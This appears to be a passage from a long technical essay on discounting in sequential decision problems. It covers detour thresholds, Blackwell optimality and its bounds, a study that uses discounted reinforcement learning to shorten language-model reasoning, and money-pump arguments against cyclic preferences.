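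With γ at 0.4 or below, the agent took the 4 every time and collected 792 in 200 steps. With γ at 0.6 or above, it always followed the chain and collected 33,000. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two, probably because the search was missing the better plan. An agent that looked only five steps ahead, for example, would never find the 1,000 and would behave like an impatient agent even with γ = 1. Lamont and colleagues suggest instead that the plans were nearly equal in value at 0.5, so that small errors in the search could tip the choice. But at γ = 0.5, following the chain is worth about 31.7 and taking the small rewards is worth 8, and an exact planner would switch at a γ of about 0.36.

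An agent that doesn't know its environment faces a similar difficulty. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) gives a small problem in which discounting selects the better policy only if γ exceeds 10/11 (about 0.909), and notes that such thresholds are hard to estimate when the dynamics are unknown. In the detour, an agent that doesn't know whether B lasts one step or ten can't tell whether it needs a γ above 0.6 or above 0.95.

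### Why the ranking of states is not enough

The ranking of states alone can't guarantee that a worse first step is worth taking if γ is below 1, however close to 1 it is. nostalgebraist's assumption of weak discounting is therefore not enough if it only means that γ is close to 1.

To see this, fix any γ below 1. Let B have utility 0, C utility 1 and A utility (1+γ)/2, which puts A between B and C, as the diagram requires. The threshold is then also (1+γ)/2, which is larger than γ, so the agent should stay in A. At γ = 0.99, for example, a utility of 0.995 for A is enough to make staying better. Conversely, for any γ above 0, giving A a utility of γ/2 makes the detour better.

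Suppose somebody could move to a slightly nicer flat after a miserable month of packing and repairs. If her utilities are 9.95 for the old flat, 0 for the month of moving and 10 for the new flat, she should move only if her monthly discount factor γ is above 0.995. With a γ of 0.99, her effective horizon is more than eight years and most people would call her patient, but she should still stay where she is. A neighbour who has the same γ and ranks the three states in the same order, but gives his old flat a utility of 6, should move.

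For any fixed utilities with C above A and A above B, the threshold is below 1, so a γ close enough to 1 will make the detour better. How close it must be depends on how strongly the agent prefers C to A and A to B, so "weak discounting" has no definite meaning here until those strengths are specified. Nostalgebraist's assumption is coherent, but it concerns γ and those strengths together.

One could try to measure the strengths by offering the agent a choice between A forever and a lottery that gives C forever with probability p and B forever otherwise. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent when (1−p)·u(B) + p·u(C) equals u(A), which with the present numbers happens at p = 0.6. This is the same equation as before with p in place of γ. One can therefore find the threshold without asking about delay, as long as the agent uses the same utilities for gambles as for sequences.

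Watching the agent in A reveals less, because an agent that stays there may have γ = 0.5 and a utility of 6 for A, or γ = 0.95 and a utility of 9.6. Tannira and Bettencourt write that "discount rates are always relative, not absolute", because the choice to wait depends on how the discount rate compares with the growth of the reward. Slower growth in the reward has the same effect on behaviour as faster discounting. Their example is food, which should seem more heavily discounted than money because it spoils, even if the discount rate is the same for both. Similarly, an agent that refuses a detour because C won't last could look impatient.

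*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) shows that changing the rewards can offset a change in γ. For any original rewards, if γ moves from one value strictly between 0 and 1 to another, one can construct new rewards that keep exactly the same policies optimal and leave the value of every state under the best policy unchanged.

This result is close to the ordinal point but doesn't prove it, because the new rewards may rank the states differently. At γ = 0.9, counting each state's own utility as the first term, the best policy gives A a value of 87, B 90 and C 100. Keeping these values at γ = 0.2 requires utilities of 69 for A, 70 for B and 80 for C. The agent still goes from A to B, but it now prefers B to A, so B is no longer a worse first step. In this example, both the detour and the original ranking can be preserved if the values are allowed to change. With utilities of 1 for A,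 0 for B and 10 for C, the detour is best whenever γ is above 0.1, so it is best at γ = 0.2.

### When the discount factor makes no difference

Some choices depend on neither γ nor the strengths of preference. For example, if the agent could jump straight from A to C, it would be better off at every step than if it stayed. In general, if one plan is at least as good as another at every step and better at some step, it ranks higher for every γ above 0, because all the weights in the discounted sum are positive. At γ = 0, the two plans tie if they lead to equally good states on the first step.

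This principle needs only the ranking of states. It doesn't cover the trip through B to a single step in C, because staying is better at the first step and worse at the second. But no γ justifies that trip either, because the running total is always higher for the agent that stays, by 6 after one step and by 2 from the second step on.

This is enough because, if γ is read as the chance that the process continues after each step, the discounted sum is the expected total when the process ends. A plan that is ahead no matter when the process ends is therefore also ahead on average, whatever the chance of ending. When C lasts two steps, the lead from staying goes from 6 to 2 to −2. Staying is then better if the process ends early and worse if it ends late, so the choice depends on γ.

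In all the detours above, the losses come before the gains. Raising γ always gives the gains more weight relative to the losses, so the ranking can reverse only once. If gains and losses alternate, the ranking may reverse several times, as Grand-Clément and Petrik show in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023).

Running totals also suggest that an agent that has to visit B once, with nothing better to follow, should put the visit off for as long as possible. Many people instead get unpleasant things over with. Tannira and Bettencourt explain this by dread, which makes every moment of waiting worse. Suppose dread lowers the utility of A from 6 to 5 until the visit is over. "A with dread" is then a separate state, and going to B is a detour from a state worth 5, through one worth 0, to one worth 6. The threshold for γ is 5/6, so an agent with γ = 0.9 should go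 at once, while one with γ = 0.8 should put the visit off.

### How long a step lasts

All these thresholds apply per step, and a step can last a second or a year. If an agent discounts at a constant rate r per unit of time and a step lasts Δ units, then

γ = exp(−rΔ)

Tannira and Bettencourt use the same exponential form and convert a discount factor per step, γ, into a rate of −ln γ. For γ = 0.99 the rate is only about 0.01 per step, but over 100 steps the weight falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

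Now suppose somebody redraws the diagram so that each step stands for 100 of the old ones. The agent hasn't changed, but its γ per step falls from 0.99 to 0.37. That is below the threshold of 0.6, so a one-step detour is no longer worthwhile. This is compatible with the earlier result because one new step in B lasts as long as 100 old ones. A longer step also brings more utility, but it multiplies the utilities of A, B and C by the same factor (about 63), so the threshold stays at 0.6.

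Drawing finer steps has the opposite effect. A discount factor of 0.99 per day becomes about 0.9996 per hour, but a day in B now takes 24 steps. A γ close to 1 may therefore reflect the diagram's short steps rather than weak discounting by the agent.

It is safer to work with T, the total time spent in B. If C lasts forever, the agent should accept the detour when exp(−rT) is above 0.6, so T must be below about 0.51/r. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the limit is just under 51 days. Counting in weeks gives nearly the same answer, since γ is about 0.932 per week and the agent accepts up to seven weekly steps, or 49 days. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the limit is about ten and a half years.

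A commenter on *a confusion about preference orderings* asked whether taking an unpleasant second job for a while counts as a state. If it does, the diagram has the same arrows whether the job lasts a month or twelve years. With the utilities used here, a person who discounts at 5% a year should take the one-month job but refuse the twelve-year one.

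## How close to 1 the discount factor must be

Each threshold so far separates two plans. A larger problem may have thousands of policies, and the best one can change several times as γ rises. If these changes stop at some γ below 1, a single policy is best for every γ between that point and 1, and "weak discounting" can mean any γ in that range. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal, after the statistician David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every problem with finitely many states and moves has at least one.

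### Why the ranking settles

Grand-Clément and Petrik go through a standard proof because they consider it little known. It begins with a single fixed policy, under which the value of a state is the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. A problem with n states therefore gives n linear equations in n unknown values. Solving them takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so each value is one polynomial in γ divided by another.

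For example, with the same utilities of 6 for A, 0 for B and 10 for C, an agent that circles from A to B to C and back to A forever collects 0, 10 and 6 on every round. The value V of this policy in A therefore satisfies V = 10γ + 6γ² + γ³V, which gives V = (10γ + 6γ²)/(1 − γ³). Staying in A is worth 6/(1 − γ).

The difference between two such ratios is also a ratio of polynomials, and it is zero only where its numerator is zero. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots unless it is zero everywhere, so two policies tie either at every γ or at only finitely many. In the example, the value of circling minus the value of staying is (4γ − 6)/(1 − γ³), which is zero only at γ = 1.5. It is negative for every γ between 0 and 1, so staying is always better.

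The rest of the proof relies on the number of policies being finite. If each of n states offers k moves, there are kⁿ policies. More complicated ways of behaving, such as changing moves from one visit to the next, can't do better than the best of these at any γ. There are finitely many pairs of policies, and in each state a pair either always ties or ties at only finitely many values of γ. The largest of these finitely many values is below 1. Between this value and 1, no two policies change order, so a policy that is best for one γ in this range is best for all of them.

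The proof also shows that the whole range of γ splits into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy (Pitera and Stettner, 2026, *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*). The proof does not show how many segments there are or where the last one begins.

### One crossing or several

Descartes' rule of signs limits how often two plans can change places as γ varies. The differences between the plans at each step form a list of gains and losses. The number of positive values of γ at which the plans tie is at most the number of sign changes in this list, ignoring zeros. For plans of finite length, these two numbers also differ by an even number if ties where one plan draws level without overtaking are counted twice.

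In the detour, the differences from staying are −6 and then +4 forever. The sign changes once, so the detour has a single threshold.

If a loss also comes at the end, there can be two crossings. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three options, which we can call cash, a large quarry and a small quarry. Cash pays 1 on the first step. The large quarry pays nothing on the first step and 6 on the second, then costs 8 to fill in on the third. The small quarry pays 8/3 on the second step and costs 16/9 on the third. After that, every option leads to the same state, where the reward is always 0. The discounted values are 1 for cash, 6γ − 8γ² for the large quarry and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² for the small one.

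| γ | Cash | Large quarry | Small quarry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1.08 | 0.96 |

The large quarry's payoffs differ from those of cash by −1, +6 and −8 in successive periods. The sign changes twice, and the options tie at γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2. The quarry is better than cash only between these values. Below 1/4, the earnings are discounted too heavily to make up for the lost cash, and above 1/2, the cost of filling in the quarry counts for too much. Someone who tried only γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.6 would find cash best both times and could wrongly assume that it was also best in between.

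The small quarry differs from cash by −1, +8/3 and −16/9, which also has two changes of sign. But the discounted difference is −(1 − 4γ/3)², so the small quarry ties with cash at γ = 3/4 and ranks below it at every other discount factor.

Cash is therefore the only Blackwell-optimal option, and it is among the best options for every γ from 1/2 upwards. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that solving the problem with a γ above 1/2 can still give a policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal. At γ = 3/4, the small quarry is as good as cash, so a program may return the quarry instead. They define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every best policy is Blackwell-optimal, which is 3/4 in this example. They write that earlier work, including a paper by Dewanto and Gallagher, had overlooked the difference between the two thresholds.

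An agent whose discount factor really is 3/4 loses nothing by choosing the small quarry. The choice is a mistake only if 3/4 was a stand-in for "close to 1", because cash is better at every other γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik also say the small quarry fails to maximise the long-run average, but this seems to be a slip. All three options end in the same state with a reward of 0, so their long-run averages are all 0.

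Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the better of two policies can change arbitrarily many times as the discount factor γ rises from 0 to 1. For any even number of chosen values between 0 and 1, there is a problem with two policies in which the best policy changes at exactly those values of γ. One policy takes a reward of 1 and stops. The other collects a series of rewards whose discounted sum is a polynomial in γ, with the rewards chosen so that the sum equals 1 at each chosen value.

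To make the ranking change at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their method gives rewards of about 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60. The differences between these rewards and those from taking 1 at once change sign four times, as Descartes' rule requires. In this example, an agent that misjudges its γ between 0.2 and 0.8 loses almost nothing, because the two policies never differ in value by more than about 0.004 in that range.

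### How near to 1 the threshold can lie

The example of the slightly nicer flat showed that the threshold can be arbitrarily close to 1 with only three states, if the utilities can be any numbers. A general bound therefore requires a limit on how finely rewards can differ. The usual assumption is that they are whole numbers between −W and W. In the detour, the threshold is then highest when B has utility −W, A has W − 1 and C has W. This threshold is 1 − 1/(2W), or 0.95 for W = 10.

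*Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds for problems with n states, rewards of this kind and probabilities that are multiples of 1/M. The bounds are on the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ instead of γ. The effective horizon is 1/ρ + 1, so a bound on ρ shows how far ahead the agent must look.

Their proof uses the fact that a policy is best if no change of move in a single state would improve it, so it is enough to compare policies that differ in one state. For each such pair, the values of ρ at which the policies tie are the roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and a degree of at most n − 1. Such a polynomial cannot have a positive root extremely close to 0, because the non-zero term with the lowest power of ρ has a coefficient of at least 1 in size, and when ρ is tiny the terms with higher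 powers are too small to cancel it. Larger coefficients allow roots closer to 0, so the main work in the proof is to limit the size of the coefficients.

The result is that any policy that is best at a given γ is Blackwell-optimal if 1/ρ is larger than

4W · M^(n−1) · K

where K is the largest number in row n+1 of Pascal's triangle. For ten states, rewards up to 10 and moves decided by coin tosses (M = 2), this is about 9.5 million steps. Grand-Clément and Petrik's 2023 bound also applies to this problem, but it would require γ to differ from 1 by less than 10⁻²⁸⁰.

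Some problems do need a very long horizon. Allamigeon and colleagues describe one with n states in which the agent can stay where it is with no reward or loss, or lose 2W − 1 units of reward to try to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The attempt works only if the agent succeeds n − 1 times in a row, each time with probability 1/M, and any failure sends it back to the start. With n = 10, W = 10 and M = 2, the agent loses 19 for a 1 in 512 chance, so the permanent reward must be worth more than 19 × 512 = 9,728 to justify trying. That requires an effective horizon of about 9,700 steps.

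Adding one state to this problem adds one coin toss and doubles the horizon needed. The general bound has the same factor M^(n−1), and this example shows that no sharper general bound can avoid exponential growth. Allamigeon and colleagues leave open whether the factor K is necessary. K is the main reason for the gap between 9,700 and 9.5 million steps, and it roughly doubles with each added state.

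If no move involves chance, M is 1 and the problem with the coin tosses becomes easy, but loops can still require long horizons. Suppose the agent can either stay put for a reward of 0 or go round a loop with ten steps of reward −1 followed by eleven of reward 1. Without discounting, each round gains 1, but because the negative rewards come first, the loop is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.991. For simple loops like this, the required horizon grows roughly with the square of the loop's length.

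More intricate loops need longer horizons. For any polynomial with whole-number coefficients and a root between 0 and 1, there is a loop whose rewards are the coefficients and whose threshold is the largest such root. The horizon needed therefore depends on how close to 1 a root of a polynomial with small coefficients can be. For infinitely many n, Allamigeon and colleagues find loops for which 1/ρ exceeds W·exp(c·(n log n)^(1/3)) for some positive constant c. They show that, for a fixed W, a horizon of the order of exp(c′·√n·log n) is always enough. Both expressions grow faster than any power of n but more slowly than an exponential in n. The true growth rate is unknown, and finding it probably requires solving a difficult problem about polynomials with many roots at exactly 1.

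### Long-run averages and ties

An agent that only wants the highest long-run average needs much less patience when moves do not involve chance. Every policy then leads along a path of at most n steps into a loop of at most n steps, which it repeats forever. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, write the discounted sum as

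g/(1−γ) + w

where g is the average reward in the loop and w is a remainder no larger than 4n times the largest reward. For example, the detour is worth 10/(1−γ) − 10 and staying in A is worth 6/(1−γ).

As γ approaches 1, the term containing g grows without limit while w stays bounded. Each loop average is a whole number divided by at most n, so if two averages differ, they differ by at least 1/n². The remainders of the two policies differ by at most 8nW. The policy with the higher average therefore has the higher discounted value whenever 1/(1−γ) exceeds 8Wn³. Allamigeon and colleagues credit this bound to Zwick and Paterson, and their method lowers it to about two thirds of Wn³.

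The cube of n grows far more slowly than the bounds for Blackwell optimality, so in large problems without chance, extreme patience is needed only to choose between policies with the same long-run average. In the coin-toss problem, however, an agent with a horizon of 9,000 steps still shouldn't try, even though trying has a long-run average of 1 and never trying has an average of 0.

Every Blackwell-optimal policy in a finite problem also has the highest long-run average reward, but a policy with the highest average need not be Blackwell-optimal. Suppose one route from A to C spends one step in B and another spends a million steps there. Both have a long-run average of 10, but the shorter route is better for every γ above 0, so only it can be Blackwell-optimal.

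Extreme thresholds in problems without chance may also be rare. Asadi and colleagues let an adversary choose the worst possible rewards and then add a small random amount to each one. With high probability, the threshold is then far enough from 1 for a standard algorithm to find the best policy in polynomial time. The average of 1/(1−γ) at the threshold can still be exponentially large, because a few unlucky draws give extremely large values. The result does not extend to the coin-toss problem, where small changes in the cost or the prize barely change the horizon needed.

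### Endless lists of policies

Blackwell's proof relies on a last crossing, which may not exist in a problem with infinitely many states. Suppose an agent receives nothing until it decides to stop. If it stops at step n, it receives n/(n+1) at that step and every later step. Stopping at step 1 gives 1/2 forever, stopping at step 2 gives 2/3, and so on. Each extra step of waiting raises the permanent reward, but by less each time.

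As a weighted average over all steps, stopping at step n is worth γ^(n−1)·n/(n+1). Waiting one more step multiplies this by γ and replaces n/(n+1) with (n+1)/(n+2). The agent gains by waiting if

γ > n(n+2)/(n+1)² = 1 − 1/(n+1)²

This threshold rises with n, so for any γ below 1 the agent waits for a while and then stops.

| γ | Effective horizon | Best step at which to stop | Permanent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
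| 0.9 | 10 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9 or 10 | 0.90 or 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 31 | 0.97 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99 or 100 | 0.99 |

The best waiting time grows roughly with the square root of the effective horizon. No policy is best for every γ close to 1, because for any n, stopping at step n + 1 is better than stopping at step n once γ exceeds 1 − 1/(n+1)². A policy that never stops earns nothing and is worse than every other policy. Any two neighbouring stopping times tie at only one value of γ, but these values (0.75, 0.889, 0.9375 and so on) form an infinite sequence approaching 1.

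Suppose instead that the agent has to stop by step 1,000. The number of states is then finite, and stopping at step 1,000 is Blackwell-optimal. It becomes the best policy when γ exceeds 1 − 1/1,000², or 0.999999. A later deadline moves this threshold closer to 1.

The long-run average is a worse guide in the endless version. It is unaffected by any finite delay, so stopping at step n + 1 always looks better than stopping at step n. An agent that follows this comparison at every step waits forever and earns nothing. With any γ below 1, however close to 1, the agent eventually stops.

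An infinite number of states does not always cause this problem. Pitera and Stettner note that counterexamples exist when the states form an infinite list and there are no further assumptions about how the process mixes between them.

Pitera and Stettner also study agents that can have to compare infinitely many policies in a finite problem. These agents care about risk as well as the expected total, and judge a policy by (1/θ)·ln E[exp(θS)], where S is the discounted sum and θ is a non-zero number that measures their attitude to risk. Discounting shrinks the stakes as time passes, so after n steps an agent chooses as if its θ were multiplied by γⁿ. As n grows, it becomes nearly neutral towards risk and may make a different move in the same state than it did at the start. There are infinitely many policies because a policy can change at every step.

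A weaker version of Blackwell's result still holds for these agents. Pitera and Stettner state it for problems in which every move has some chance of leading to every state. For any n, repeating forever the rule that the discounting agent uses at step n gives the best risk-sensitive long-run average, if γ is close enough to 1. How close γ must be may depend on n.

### Shorter reasoning in language models

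*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) uses weak discounting to shorten the reasoning that language models write before answering mathematics problems. Each step is one token, which is a word or part of a word. The model gets a reward of 1 at the end if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Let p be the chance of a correct answer and L the average length of the successful attempts. For γ close to 1, the expected discounted reward is approximately

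p · (1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

As γ approaches 1, any difference in p eventually outweighs any difference in L. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful attempts. This also holds when the agent can choose only from a limited set of policies, provided the set contains a Blackwell-optimal policy. Every finite set does.

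The paper illustrates the theorem with three policies. Two always succeed, but one is faster on average, and the third is faster still but succeeds only with probability p. For example, suppose the faster reliable policy takes three steps with probability 0.8 and four with probability 0.2, while the risky policy takes two steps and succeeds 80% of the time. Without discounting, the two reliable policies tie. With γ between about 0.83 and 1, the faster reliable policy is best. Below that, the risky policy is best despite its 20% chance of failure.

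Ayoub and colleagues trained four models, with and without discounting, using GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for every token of reasoning, but did not discount for tokens in the final answer or discount the separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted over the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, and the model sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

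Discounting can also shorten a model's answers so quickly that the model loses its ability to reason. To prevent this, Ayoub and colleagues penalised large departures from a recent copy of the model, and they updated that copy during training. Shorter answers also provide less training text, so where this mattered they adjusted the number of attempts to make the total amount of text comparable.

The table gives seven of their twelve comparisons. MATH is a set of competition problems, AIME is an American mathematics contest, and OLYMPIAD contains olympiad-level problems.

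| Model and test | Accuracy, no discounting | Accuracy, discounting | Tokens, no discounting | Tokens, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |
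| Qwen2.5 14B, OLYMPIAD | 35.13% | 34.76% | 798 | 684 |

Responses became shorter in all twelve comparisons, by 13% to 43%. Accuracy fell in three of them, by at most 1.24 percentage points. The larger gains in accuracy are weak evidence that discounting improves reasoning. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain of about five points is fewer than two extra correct answers.

Accuracy held up partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. For each model and dataset, they tried several values, kept those for which training accuracy was at least as high as without discounting, and reported the one with the shortest responses. The results show that such a γ existed for these models and that its benefits carried over to test problems, but not that a γ chosen in advance would have been close enough to 1 to preserve accuracy.

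Even a γ very close to 1 can be too low, because each token counts as a step. On GSM8K, discounting shortened the responses of Qwen2.5 7B by about 48 tokens. An agent that exactly maximised the discounted reward would have accepted a cut of that size at any γ below about 0.9998, even if the cut had lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

In a separate experiment, Ayoub and colleagues varied γ while training a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K. Lower values reliably gave shorter responses, but accuracy fell when discounting was too strong.

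## Preference cycles and money pumps under discounting

An agent with state utilities never has a preference cycle among its plans, whatever its discount factor γ, because the discounted sum gives each plan one number. If plan Q has a higher number than plan P, and plan R has a higher number than Q, then R also has a higher number than P. Changing γ can reorder the plans several times, but each value of γ still ranks them from best to worst.

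An agent with a preference cycle has no state utilities to discount, so it needs another rule for choosing plans from its preferences between states. *a confusion about preference orderings* leaves open whether a sensible rule exists. The rule used below is an assumption, and the example built on it is only an illustration.

### An agent that pays to go in a circle

Two plans can be compared by measuring, at each step, how strongly the agent prefers the first plan's state to the second's, multiplying this by the step's discount weight, and adding up the results. If the agent has a utility for each state, these strengths are differences in utility and the total is the difference between the plans' discounted sums, so the rule agrees with ordinary discounting. If the agent's preferences are cyclic, the rule still compares any two plans, but the comparisons may not form a ranking.

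Suppose the agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, each with a strength of 4. Each dollar counts for 1 at every step the agent has it, and each trade costs $1. The agent starts in A with $10 and can trade once per step, from A to B, B to C or C back to A. It can stay in A with $10, stop in B with $9, stop in C with $8, or return to A and stop there with $7.

| Comparison | Step 1 | Step 2 | Each later step | The plan named first wins if |
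|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at B or stay in A | +3 | +3 | +3 | always |
| Stop at C or stop at B | 0 | +3 | +3 | γ is above 0 |
| Full circle or stop at C | 0 | 0 | +3 | γ is above 0 |
| Stop at C or stay in A | +3 | −6 | −6 | γ is below 1/3 |
| Full circle or stop at B | 0 | +3 | −6 | γ is between 0 and 1/3 |
| Full circle or stay in A | +3 | −6 | −3 | γ is below 0.382 |

For example, an agent that stops at C is in B with $9 at the first step, which is better than A with $10 by 4 − 1 = 3. From then on it is in C with $8, which is worse than A with $10 by 4 + 2 = 6. The discounted total is 3 − 6γ/(1−γ), which is positive only if γ is below 1/3.

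Below 1/3, the verdicts form an orderly ranking, with the full circle first, then stopping at C, then stopping at B, and staying in A last. The agent knows it will end in A with $7 but chooses the full circle anyway, because it gets to B at once and gives little weight to what follows. If the trader keeps the offers open, the agent's best plan is to trade ten times and end in B with no money.

When γ is above 1/3, stopping at B beats staying, stopping at C beats stopping at B, and staying beats stopping at C. The full circle beats stopping at C but loses to stopping at B. Every plan loses to some other plan, so none is best. Moving γ closer to 1 doesn't change this. Each pair of plans settles into a fixed order, as in Blackwell's proof, but here those orders form a cycle.

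This agent therefore has a best plan only if it discounts strongly, and following that plan means paying to return to the state where it started.

### How the threshold depends on the strengths

Let g be the strength of each preference and c the cost of a trade, with g larger than c. Stopping at C then puts the agent ahead by g − c at the first step and behind by g + 2c at every later one. It beats staying when

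γ < (g − c) / (2g + c)

The threshold is always below 1/2 and approaches it as trades become cheaper. With strengths of 4 and a cost of one cent, it is about 0.498. More expensive trades lower it, because the agent must discount the future more heavily to disregard the cost.

The limit of 1/2 disappears if the strengths are unequal. Write g₁ for the strength of the preference for B over A, g₂ for C over B and g₃ for A over C, all larger than c. Stopping at C now beats staying when

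γ < (g₁ − c) / (g₁ + g₃ + c)

This threshold can be as close to 1 as we like if the agent prefers B to A much more strongly than it prefers A to C. But the agent ranks the full circle first only if it also ranks it above stopping at B, which requires γ to be below (g₂ − c)/(g₁ + g₂ + c). Both thresholds are close to 1 if g₂ is much larger than g₁, and g₁ is much larger than g₃ and c.

For instance, with strengths of 40, 800 and 2 and trades at $1, the thresholds are about 0.907 and 0.950. An agent with γ = 0.9 would rank the full circle first and knowingly pay $3 to end where it started. For any γ below 1, some strengths make the agent rank the full circle first. But if the strengths are fixed, the preferences among plans become cyclic again when γ is close enough to 1.

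### Pumps designed for planners

Philosophers who write about money pumps usually consider only what the agent holds at the end. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. He also requires the agent to know all the offers in advance, because an agent can lose money to someone who knows more without being irrational.

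An agent that knows the offers can use backward induction. It predicts what it would do at the last offer, uses that prediction to choose at the one before, and works back to the present. Suppose a trader offers the same three trades as before but charges only for the last, and the agent still prefers A with the charge deducted (A−) to C. The agent would then accept A− at the last offer. At the second offer, it therefore chooses between keeping B and ending with A−, and it keeps B. So it accepts only the first trade and ends with B, and the pump fails.

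In 2000, Wlodek Rabinowicz published a pump that works despite this reasoning. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a simplified version with three rounds, in which the trader repeats any offer that the agent refuses. In the last round, the agent accepts whatever the trader offers. In the second round, an agent holding B will end with A− if it accepts and with C if it refuses, so it accepts. An agent still holding A will end with C if it accepts and with B if it refuses, so it also accepts. In the first round, the agent therefore chooses between ending with A− and ending with C. It accepts, makes all three trades, and ends with A−.

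This calculation assumes that the agent would still act rationally after refusing the first offer. But if backward induction is correct, refusing that offer is irrational, and an agent that has made one mistake might expect to make others. Once it doubts its later choices, it can no longer reason backward from them.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's redesigned pump avoids this difficulty. The agent again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

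1. The trader offers to take a small payment and leave the agent with A.
2. If the agent refuses, the trader offers C for A.
3. If the agent refuses again, the trader offers B for A.

At the third offer, the agent would take B. At the second, it would take C, because it prefers C to B. At the first offer, it therefore chooses between A− and C, and it pays to keep A.

We can defend this result by assuming only that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself to stay rational, as long as all its choices so far have been rational. Suppose that refusing the first two offers were rational. The agent would then take B at the third, having refused C, which it prefers to B. Refusing the second offer is therefore irrational. Suppose instead that refusing the first offer alone were rational. The agent would then take C at the second, having refused A−, which it prefers to C. Refusing the first offer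 is therefore irrational too, so the agent must pay.

The loss can be large. If each preference in the cycle holds despite a price difference of one cent, the trader can add many more offers to the sequence, each one cent cheaper than the last. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a version with about 100 million offers, in which the agent accepts the first and pays just over $1,000,000.

All these arguments assume that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, not on past choices. Gustafsson calls this assumption Decision-Tree Separability. The arguments also assume that the possibility of exploitation shows that cyclic preferences are irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether it does. In his later book, Gustafsson argues that it does, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the luck of never meeting a trader who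 would exploit them.

### Pumps that take time

None of these arguments includes a discount factor. Omitting it is reasonable if the trades follow each other quickly. In the story that opens Gustafsson's book, a dean sells a new professor one employment contract after another in a single conversation, and the professor never works under the contracts in between.

If the outcomes are whole plans, discounting has shaped the agent's preferences before the pump begins. In the four-plan example with γ above 1/3, the agent has a preference cycle among staying in A, stopping at B and stopping at C. A trader who sold contracts for these plans could use the cycle to pump money from the agent. With γ below 1/3, the four plans contain no cycle for the trader to exploit.

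But an agent may also care about what it holds between offers. To see how this affects each pump, we can apply the rule from the four-plan example, with strengths of 4 and one offer per step. In the redesigned pump, the opening payment is $1 and the other offers are free, while in the other two pumps every trade costs $1.

| Pump | The agent ends in A with less money if |
|---|---|
| Three trades in a row | γ is between 0 and 1/3 |
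| Three rounds with repeated offers | γ has any value |
| Payment offered first | γ is above 1/2 |

With three trades in a row, an agent in B compares staying there with moving to C for one step and then back to A. Moving is better by 3 at the next step and worse by 6 at every later one, so the agent moves only if γ is below 1/3. If γ is above 1/3, it stops at B, as it would under backward induction when only the final outcome matters.

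Discounting makes no difference when the trader repeats the offers. An agent that accepts at once goes through B, C and A, while one that first refuses goes through A, B and C. The agent that accepts is always one trade ahead, which is worth 3 at every step, so it accepts whatever weight it gives to each step.

When the trader asks for the payment first, weak discounting makes the agent vulnerable. Taking C at the second offer is worse by 4 at the next step than keeping A, but better by 4 at every later step than B, which the agent would otherwise take. The agent therefore prefers C if γ is above 1/2. Knowing this, it pays $1 at the first offer, because having A with $9 forever is then better than one more step in A with $10 followed by C. An agent with γ below 1/2 would refuse twice and take B without paying.

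This last pump is also the clearest case of exploitation. The agent has A with $9 at every step, which is worse at any discount factor than the A with $10 it could have had. An impatient agent that makes three trades in a row, by contrast, gets one step in B and one in C for its money. If γ is below 0.382, it even prefers this to staying in A. Gustafsson's principle against exploitation forbids only paying for something that one could have kept for free, so this agent doesn't violate it.

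A trader who controls the timing of offers can change the agent's discount factor per step. An extremely impatient agent, with γ = 0.1 per day, would escape if the offers came daily. If they come hourly, its γ is about 0.908 per step, and it pays the trader. Longer gaps between offers lower γ per step. An agent with γ = 0.9 per day will complete the cycle in three trades if the trades are 11 days apart, because its γ is then about 0.31 per step, but the trader is then effectively renting out B and C for 11 days each.

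Critics also object that money-pump arguments prove too much, because an endless series of offers seems to leave even agents without cyclic preferences worse off. Suppose a trader offers one more dollar each time, but anyone who accepts every offer must return all the money and pay a penalty. An agent that likes money should accept each offer considered by itself. Gustafsson replies that an agent using backward induction can't be rationally required to accept every offer. If it were, it would foresee the penalty and refuse the first offer.

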